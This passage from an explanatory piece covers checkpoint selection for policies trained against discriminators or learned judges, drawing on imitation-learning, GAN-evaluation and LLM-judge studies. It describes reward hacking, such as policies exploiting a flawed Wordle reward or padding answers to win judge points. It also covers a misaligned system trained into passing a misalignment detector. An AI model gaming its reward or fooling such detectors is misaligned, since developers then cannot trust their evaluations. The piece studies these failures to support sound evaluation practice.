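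The evidence for this hack is thin. Each group consisted of eight games on the same hidden word, and the three averages in the table match 43, 48 and 30 turns divided by eight. Each average may therefore describe a single word, and a hard word also leads to longer games and more points. Part of the apparent hack could be chance, in which case the highest reward would reflect a hard word. The author also gives no true reward for the middle of the run and used only one random seed.

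In another attempt, the author used the flawed reward directly to select games for training. The model played 12 games on each of 120 words, and the author kept the three games per word with the highest summed reward and trained the model to imitate them. Its true reward fell from 0.253 to 0.172. The average flawed reward per turn also fell, from 0.391 to 0.365, because the selection had favoured long games more than games that collected yellow letters skilfully.

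The post also contains a case of the winner's curse. To get hacking policies to study, the author eventually trained the model to imitate a scripted cheat. One version passed the author's test for a hack, with a true reward 0.051 below the starting model's. This lucky measurement might have stayed in the findings, but the version's weights had not saved properly and the author had to train it again. Two repetitions gave differences of −0.002 and +0.002, so the author withdrew the result.

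Checking a second measure doesn't always reveal a hack. Another of these policies won 64.5% of its games, up from 53.0% for the starting model, but its true reward fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it won more slowly. A developer who checked only the win rate would have chosen it over the starting model.

### When the score is still informative

Discriminator scores can still help in choosing a checkpoint. If one fixed discriminator scores every checkpoint, and its errors are small and unrelated to how good the checkpoint is, the checkpoint with the highest score is close to the best in quality.

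Comparing every checkpoint with many discriminators can help too. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) saved 20 image generators and 20 discriminators from a single training run and tested every generator against every discriminator. A generator won a point whenever a discriminator misjudged one of its pictures or a real one. Its win rate, averaged over all 20 discriminators, tracked the progress of training about as well as a standard measure of picture quality. For hand-drawn apples, which had no standard measure, a related rating matched the researchers' own impression of the drawings better than two measures borrowed from another set of images.

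Their experiment also supports the point about discriminators that change during training. When they left out matches between generators and discriminators from distant stages of training, the average win rate stopped being informative. Matches between early generators and late discriminators had been among the most useful. A chess-style rating system still worked on the remaining matches because it accounts for each opponent's strength. A training log contains only matches between generators and discriminators from the same stage, with no correction for the discriminator's strength.

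The tournament rates each player relative to the others, so the ratings show which checkpoint is better but not whether any is good. A generator that makes only a few kinds of picture can get a high rating, because the discriminators score one picture at a time. If all 20 discriminators come from the same run, they may also share a weakness that the policy has learned to exploit, and averaging their scores wouldn't remove it.

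Developers still choose checkpoints by the training reward. *PragReST* (2026) trains language models to understand implied meaning and saves a checkpoint after every update. It then scores each checkpoint on a fixed set of new questions, using the same judge that provided the training reward, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. This avoids several of the problems above, because the judge and questions are the same for every checkpoint and a policy can't score well by memorizing answers. But a policy that has learned to exploit the judge's errors in training will probably exploit them on the new questions too.

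### Selecting with a measure and training on it

Selection puts less pressure on a measure than training does. A 2025 post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, illustrates this with misaligned AI systems, which have goals their developers didn't intend. Suppose only 10% of the available training methods produce an aligned system, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers train systems by randomly chosen methods and discard each one that fails until one passes, that system has a 50% chance of being aligned, because out of 100 such systems, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones would pass on average.

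If they add the test to the training objective instead, training can turn a misaligned system that fails into a misaligned system that passes. The chance that a passing system is aligned then falls back to about 10%. The post presents the 50% as a mathematical consequence of the set-up and the 10% as a likely outcome, since nobody can be sure how training will go.

In an everyday example, Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence without telling them why. Bob uses the same test, but first puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so anyone can look up the translation. Only Alice's result is good evidence of who speaks French.

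Choosing a checkpoint requires a measure that training hasn't used, because the policy has already had the chance to learn how to pass the discriminator that trained it. For example, suppose 10 of 100 systems are aligned, and nine of those pass a test. If training on the test raises the share of misaligned systems that pass from 10% to 90%, then 81 misaligned systems pass too. A system that passes then has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as one picked at random.

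*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a separate detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a language model against an ordinary reward model. When graded by GPT-4, the resulting policy did much better than one trained without the detector, and better than one constrained by a KL penalty.

A measure kept out of training can still fail. The post concedes that if only 1% of systems are aligned, and aligned systems are only twice as likely as the others to pass, selection raises the chance of alignment to just 2%. Repeated searching can also make a measure less reliable, because developers use earlier results to decide what to try next. One commenter objected that the methods might succeed or fail together. That concern is stronger for checkpoints from a single run, because if the policy began exploiting the discriminator early, there may be no good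 checkpoint to select.

Holding a measure out of training also has a drawback, since training on it could have improved the policy. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that an ordinary training objective already contains many partial measures of what developers want, and that some are more useful in training and others for evaluation. The measures developers leave out of training determine how well they can evaluate the result and affect how often they will have to retrain.

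## What can be used to choose a checkpoint instead?

The most direct measure is the true reward, and researchers often use it to choose policies in experiments. Hussenot and colleagues call this a major flaw in how the field evaluates imitation learning, because a developer who had the true reward could train on it instead. *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024), which covers two-armed robots, still used this approach. It tested each combination of settings ten times during training, with ten attempts per test, and tuned every algorithm to maximise the best of those ten averages. The results show what each algorithm can do with help that most users won't have, and taking the best of ten short tests also favours lucky results.

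### A test with simulated developers

Hussenot and colleagues trained more than 10,000 agents to find out what a developer without the true reward should use. Five of their nine simulated tasks involved walking or running, and in the other four a robot hand had to align a pen, move an object, open a door or hammer a nail. They compared plain copying, adversarial imitation and PWIL (Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning). Like adversarial imitation, PWIL uses reinforcement learning, but it has no discriminator and calculates its reward from the distance between the policy's behaviour and the demonstrations.

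For each algorithm and task, they trained 500 agents, with 100 configurations for each of five random seeds. A configuration is a combination of settings, such as the learning rate, the network size and the formula that turns D into a reward. They evaluated every agent 20 times during training.

They then simulated 100 developers for each algorithm and task. Each developer drew 25 of the 100 configurations at random and chose one of the 25 final policies using a stand-in measure, and the researchers looked up the true reward of that choice. In a second version, the developer could also choose a partly trained policy, which gave 500 candidates instead of 25. The developers used four stand-in measures:

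- **Action error** is the average squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's, in situations taken from the demonstrations. It doesn't require running the policy.
- **State divergence** is the distance between the situations the policy visits and those in the demonstrations.
- **Random network distillation** measures how familiar the policy's situations are. One network learns to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed, using only situations from the demonstrations. Its predictions tend to be worse in unfamiliar situations.
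- **Imitation return** is the total reward the policy collects in an episode from the reward it trained on, which for adversarial imitation comes from the discriminator.

The researchers measured state divergence with the Wasserstein distance, after scaling each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1. For a single coordinate and two lists of equal length, this is the average absolute difference between matching entries once both lists are sorted. If the demonstrations visit positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, a policy that visits 0, 1, 2 and 2 has a distance of 0.25, and a policy that stays at 0 has a distance of 1.5.

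In the block-moving robot example, checkpoint A succeeds in 60% of its runs, B in 10% and C in 40%. Suppose that B hovers in all its other runs, while A and C end theirs with the arm and the block both in the wrong place. With the features a (arm over the box) and b (block inside it), every demonstration ends at (1, 1). A hovering run ends at a distance of 1 from that point, and a complete failure at a distance of √2, or 1.41. The average distances are 0.57 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.85 for C. A's is the lowest, so state divergence selects A, which both ways of using the discriminator's score had missed.

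State divergence can still rank a worse policy above a better one, as the discriminator's score can. A policy that succeeded in 20% of its runs and failed completely in the rest would have a distance of 1.13, worse than B's, even though it would succeed twice as often as B. The distance weights the arm and the block equally, but only the block matters for the task.

### What the simulated developers got

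State divergence was the best substitute for the true reward with all three algorithms. When developers used it to choose the algorithm as well as the configuration, their policies earned about as much true reward as the demonstrator in both the walking and hand tasks.

Choosing checkpoints by imitation return worked poorly. It was usually worse than using action error, and matched it only for PWIL on the walking tasks. Using action error gave at least 75% of the demonstrator's reward for some combinations of algorithm and task. But it favoured plain copying even when another algorithm was better, probably because copying trains on this same error. Random network distillation worked well for walking but less well for the hand, where the starting situations vary more.

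Using state divergence to choose a partly trained policy almost always helped, unless the final policies had already nearly solved the task. Choosing with a less reliable measure could hurt. Calculating the measures on demonstrations kept out of training made little difference, so Hussenot and colleagues suggest that training on all the demonstrations may be better.

They also tested how well each measure ranked policies from different stages of training, using a set with equal shares of bad, middling and good policies. They calculated each measure's rank correlation with the true reward, and the probability that it preferred a random good policy to a random poor one. A policy counted as good if it earned at least 75% of the demonstrator's reward. State divergence did best on both tests, and the researchers say the measures "somewhat preserve" the true ranking. Choosing a checkpoint is harder,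 because a developer has to find the best policy among several good ones.

The results also suggest that published scores can be too optimistic. On the hand tasks, all three algorithms did much better when developers chose configurations by the true reward than by a stand-in for it. Some policies chosen by true reward outperformed the demonstrator they were trained to imitate. The researchers attribute this to the selection process.

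### Why imitation return did badly

Hussenot and colleagues attribute the score's unreliability in adversarial imitation to the changing discriminator. Totals are also hard to compare across reward formulas. If the discriminator outputs D = 0.5 at each of 1,000 steps, the total reward is 693 with −log(1 − D), −693 with log D, and 0 with log D − log(1 − D). A developer comparing three policies, one trained with each formula, would choose the first, although the discriminator scored all three the same.

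Some of the failure therefore probably comes from comparing different configurations. Imitation return might work better for choosing among checkpoints from a single run, where the formula stays the same, but the study didn't test this separately.

PWIL has no discriminator, yet its imitation return was also a poor guide on the hand tasks, so a changing discriminator can't be the whole explanation. PWIL's reward comes from an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance, and the researchers suspect this bound is too far from the true distance.

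### Borrowing settings from another task

A developer could also tune an algorithm on similar tasks that have a true reward and reuse the settings. This worked better when developers tuned on more tasks, but using state divergence on the actual task worked better than even tuning on all the other tasks in the same group. Reusing the best stopping time from other tasks almost always gave worse results than training to the end.

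The table shows some of the results that Hussenot and colleagues report for adversarial imitation, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the demonstrator:

| Configuration chosen by true reward on | Door | Hammer | Pen | Humanoid walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | 1.04 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| Moving an object by hand | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| The one-legged robot Hopper | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

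The main advantage of transferring settings between tasks is that a developer doesn't have to tune again for each new one. Settings from one hand task worked well on the other three but were useless for the humanoid, and settings from Hopper failed on all four hand tasks. Transfer worked better for plain copying, which is a simpler algorithm.

Hussenot and colleagues conclude that developers can often choose good enough settings without the true reward. Their evidence comes from simulations in which the policy observes everything relevant and the demonstrations are good. They leave flawed demonstrations, partial observation and camera images as open problems. Measuring the distance between raw images wouldn't work well because a change in lighting can alter more pixels than moving a block. The researchers suggest using another network to convert each image into a short list of numbers, but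 the measure then depends on which details that network preserves, a problem that also arises with text.

### Comparing actions more carefully

Measuring state divergence requires running every checkpoint, which is slow and sometimes unsafe on a real robot. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) try to make action error more reliable so that developers can rank checkpoints from recordings alone. Their robots learned by copying rather than from a discriminator, so their work doesn't replicate the earlier study.

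Ordinary action error penalizes a harmless deviation as much as a disastrous one of the same size, and it gives full credit for actions after a mistake that would already have ruined the attempt. Suppose that in a ten-step task, robot A copies the demonstrator perfectly except for an error of 3 at the third step, where it drops a cup. Robot B makes a harmless error of 1 at every step. The average squared error is 0.9 for A and 1.0 for B, so A ranks higher despite dropping the cup.

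RACE first measures how much successful recordings differ from one another in similar situations, and uses this to set a threshold. An error within the threshold scores 1, and a larger one scores

e^−(error/threshold − 1).

At each step, RACE multiplies all the scores so far, then averages these products over the recording. With a threshold of 1, robot B scores 1 at every step. Robot A's product falls to e^−2, or about 0.14, at the third step and stays there, so its average is 0.31.

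The researchers tested this on eight simulated tasks, with 12 checkpoints per run and ten successful recordings that they had kept out of training. The last column gives the gap in success rate between the best checkpoint and the chosen one, as a share of the gap between the best and the worst:

| Measure | Rank correlation with success | Shortfall of the chosen checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 8% |
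| Distance from expert actions in similar situations | 0.60 | 15% |
| Training loss on the new recordings | 0.52 | 24% |
| Action error | −0.22 | 50% |

Two kinds of disturbance changed one policy's action error by almost the same amount. Small disturbances throughout the task lowered its success rate by 4 percentage points, while larger ones at the critical moments lowered it by 40. The RACE score fell by 1% in the first case and 53% in the second.

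RACE ranks checkpoints but doesn't estimate their success rates, and it can't show whether a policy would recover from a mistake. Its average correlation across three kinds of recordings was 0.80 with settings tuned for each task and 0.69 with the same settings for every task. A developer who doesn't know the success rates has no obvious way to tune the settings. Kim and colleagues say that developers still have to test the selected checkpoints on the robot.

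### Checking a few candidates directly

Measuring success directly avoids most of these problems, but it takes many attempts. Kim and colleagues checked their measure with 1,800 real-robot attempts, 30 for each checkpoint on each task. Even 30 attempts give only a rough estimate. If two checkpoints have true success rates of 60% and 50%, the better one will score higher only about 78% of the time with 30 attempts each, and about 98% with 200.

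Testing 50 checkpoints 30 times each takes 1,500 attempts. A developer could instead pick five candidates with a measure that is quick to compute and test each 100 times, which takes 500. In the simulations, RACE's top five out of 12 contained the best checkpoint in 95% of runs. A good checkpoint that the measure ranks low would never get tested, though.

People can judge generated text and images, but they don't all notice the same things. Olsson and colleagues mention a deep-learning researcher who could almost perfectly recognize generated images that fooled many paid online workers. Hussenot and colleagues warn that choosing policies by biased human judgement can produce biased policies.

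### Training a new classifier for each checkpoint

A discriminator trained from scratch for each checkpoint makes the scores easier to compare. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, studied this method as a way of testing whether two samples come from the same distribution. To choose a checkpoint, a developer would:

1. Collect equal numbers of policy outputs and demonstrations that the policy hasn't trained on.
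2. Mix them and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a new classifier on the training set to tell the two sources apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set, and prefer the checkpoint with the accuracy closest to 50%.

Suppose that success is the only visible difference between the robot's runs and the demonstrations. An ideal classifier labels every success a demonstration and every failure a policy output. It correctly labels all the demonstrations, along with 40% of A's runs, 90% of B's and 60% of C's. Its accuracy is therefore 70% for A, 95% for B and 80% for C, which ranks them correctly because lower accuracy means more successes.

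The co-trained discriminator may have overfitted to quirks of the policy it trained with. A new classifier starts without this history, but it can still learn an irrelevant difference. If the arm jerks slightly in every run of checkpoint A, the classifier can reach 100% accuracy for A, which puts A last in the ranking.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained image generators of different sizes for between 1 and 200 passes over the data, then tested whether classifiers could tell 10,000 examples from each generator apart from real pictures. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, even for generators whose pictures looked good, because all the generated pictures contained a faint checkerboard pattern. When the researchers gave the classifiers features from a network trained on natural photographs instead of raw pixels, they could use the test to rank the generators. They thought the rankings could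 help developers choose a model or decide when to stop training, but acknowledged that the rankings are hard to evaluate objectively.

The test also needs a lot of data. If two sources are identical, accuracy on n test examples varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). That is half a percentage point for 10,000 examples but 7 points for 50. A developer with 25 spare robot demonstrations and 25 policy runs has only 50 examples and must use some of them to train the classifier. A simpler classifier needs fewer training examples, which leaves more for the test, but it misses subtler differences.

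### Tournaments between checkpoints

Developers can test every policy against all the discriminators they saved during training, which avoids training new classifiers. Olsson and colleagues' tournaments, described earlier, did this for image generators from a single run. The researchers also ran a larger tournament with six image models, using discriminators from several training runs. The discriminators could judge pictures from generators they had never trained against, and the rankings roughly agreed with human preferences.

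Discriminators from other runs may help when those from the policy's own run share a weakness. The researchers also entered real pictures as a competitor, which gives a reference point for the generators' ratings. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that people could also act as discriminators.

With 50 policies and 50 discriminators, a full tournament has 2,500 matches, but a chess-style rating system can work with fewer. Olsson and colleagues offer no theory of when a discriminator will judge unfamiliar outputs correctly, and they tested image generators rather than policies trained by reinforcement learning.

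### An independent judge with a length limit

For language models, a common solution is to have a separate model grade the answers. Ye and colleagues trained their student models against a discriminator but chose checkpoints using GPT-4o, which took no part in the training. GPT-4o first wrote its own answer to each question, then graded both that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. In each experiment, they kept the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length.

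The length limit addresses a known weakness of model judges. GPT-4o had instructions to rate the level of detail along with helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, so a student could gain points by writing more. A limit is an easy way to rule out checkpoints like the ones whose answers grew to 1,300 tokens. But it catches only the exploit the developer thought of, and the paper doesn't give the limit used.

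The paper also doesn't mention a separate set of questions for choosing checkpoints. If the researchers chose them using the 500 questions from their main test, the reported scores are somewhat too high. If 50 checkpoints were equally good and chance moved each average score by about 0.3 points, the highest-scoring one would look almost 0.7 points better than it is. For comparison, the 7-billion-parameter student's lead over plain imitation was 1.6 points.

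Checkpoint selection is unlikely to explain that whole lead, because the researchers chose the plain-imitation checkpoints by the same rule. The adversarially trained student also led by 1.3 to 1.9 points on three other sets of questions. In almost all the human-graded comparisons, the adversarially trained students won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

### When does a second judge help?

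A second judge is useful when it makes different mistakes from the one that trained the policy. Consider again the 50 checkpoints of which ten exploit the first judge. Those ten are on average 2 points worse than the others, but the first judge overrates them by 6. Both judges also make random errors with a standard deviation of 2, independently of each other. The chosen checkpoint then has the following true quality on average:

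| How the developer chooses | True quality |
|---|---|
| First judge | −1.1 |
| Average of both judges, if the exploit doesn't fool the second | 0.3 |
| Second judge alone, if the exploit doesn't fool it | 0.9 |
| Second judge alone, if the exploit fools it equally | −1.1 |

In this example, including the first judge makes the selection worse, because its inflated scores still raise the exploiters' average. A developer who has a judge with different weaknesses should therefore consider leaving the training judge out of the selection. The second judge adds almost nothing if the exploit fools both. This can happen even when the judges are separate models, as when Liu and colleagues' policy fooled both its gold judge and GPT-4.1.

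A developer may make two judges less likely to share errors by using a model from another company for the second, giving it different instructions (as Damani and colleagues did for their stories) or relying on a different kind of evidence. A program that runs the code or a person who checks the facts probably has less in common with a language-model judge than another language model does. To check for shared errors, the developer can collect outputs that fooled the first judge and measure how many also fool the second.

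### Why repeated use wears out a measure

Each time a developer uses a measure to make a choice, the measure's errors influence the result. Choosing one of 50 checkpoints transfers at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, of information from the measure to the chosen policy, which is very little compared with training, where thousands of scores can be used. But if the developer repeats the process 20 times, changing the training method after every result, the limit on selection rises to about 113 bits.

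Suppose a judge overrates answers with a confident introduction. The developer tries a new training method each week and keeps it if the judge's score rises. The developer tends to keep methods that produce confident introductions, and later methods build on them. After enough weeks, the developer has optimized the policy for the judge's weakness, even though the judge never supplied a reward in training.

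*Using Skill Rating as Fitness on the Evolution of GANs* (2020) automates this kind of repeated selection, using tournament ratings to decide which generators and discriminators survive and reproduce in each generation. This may produce better networks, but the ratings are no longer an independent check on them.

Machine learning developers usually choose a model with one set of data and measure its performance on another. For a policy trained against a discriminator, this means holding back some questions, demonstrations or robot tests until they have chosen a checkpoint. If they then choose a different checkpoint because the final test went badly, that test has become part of the selection, and they need a new test to measure the new checkpoint.
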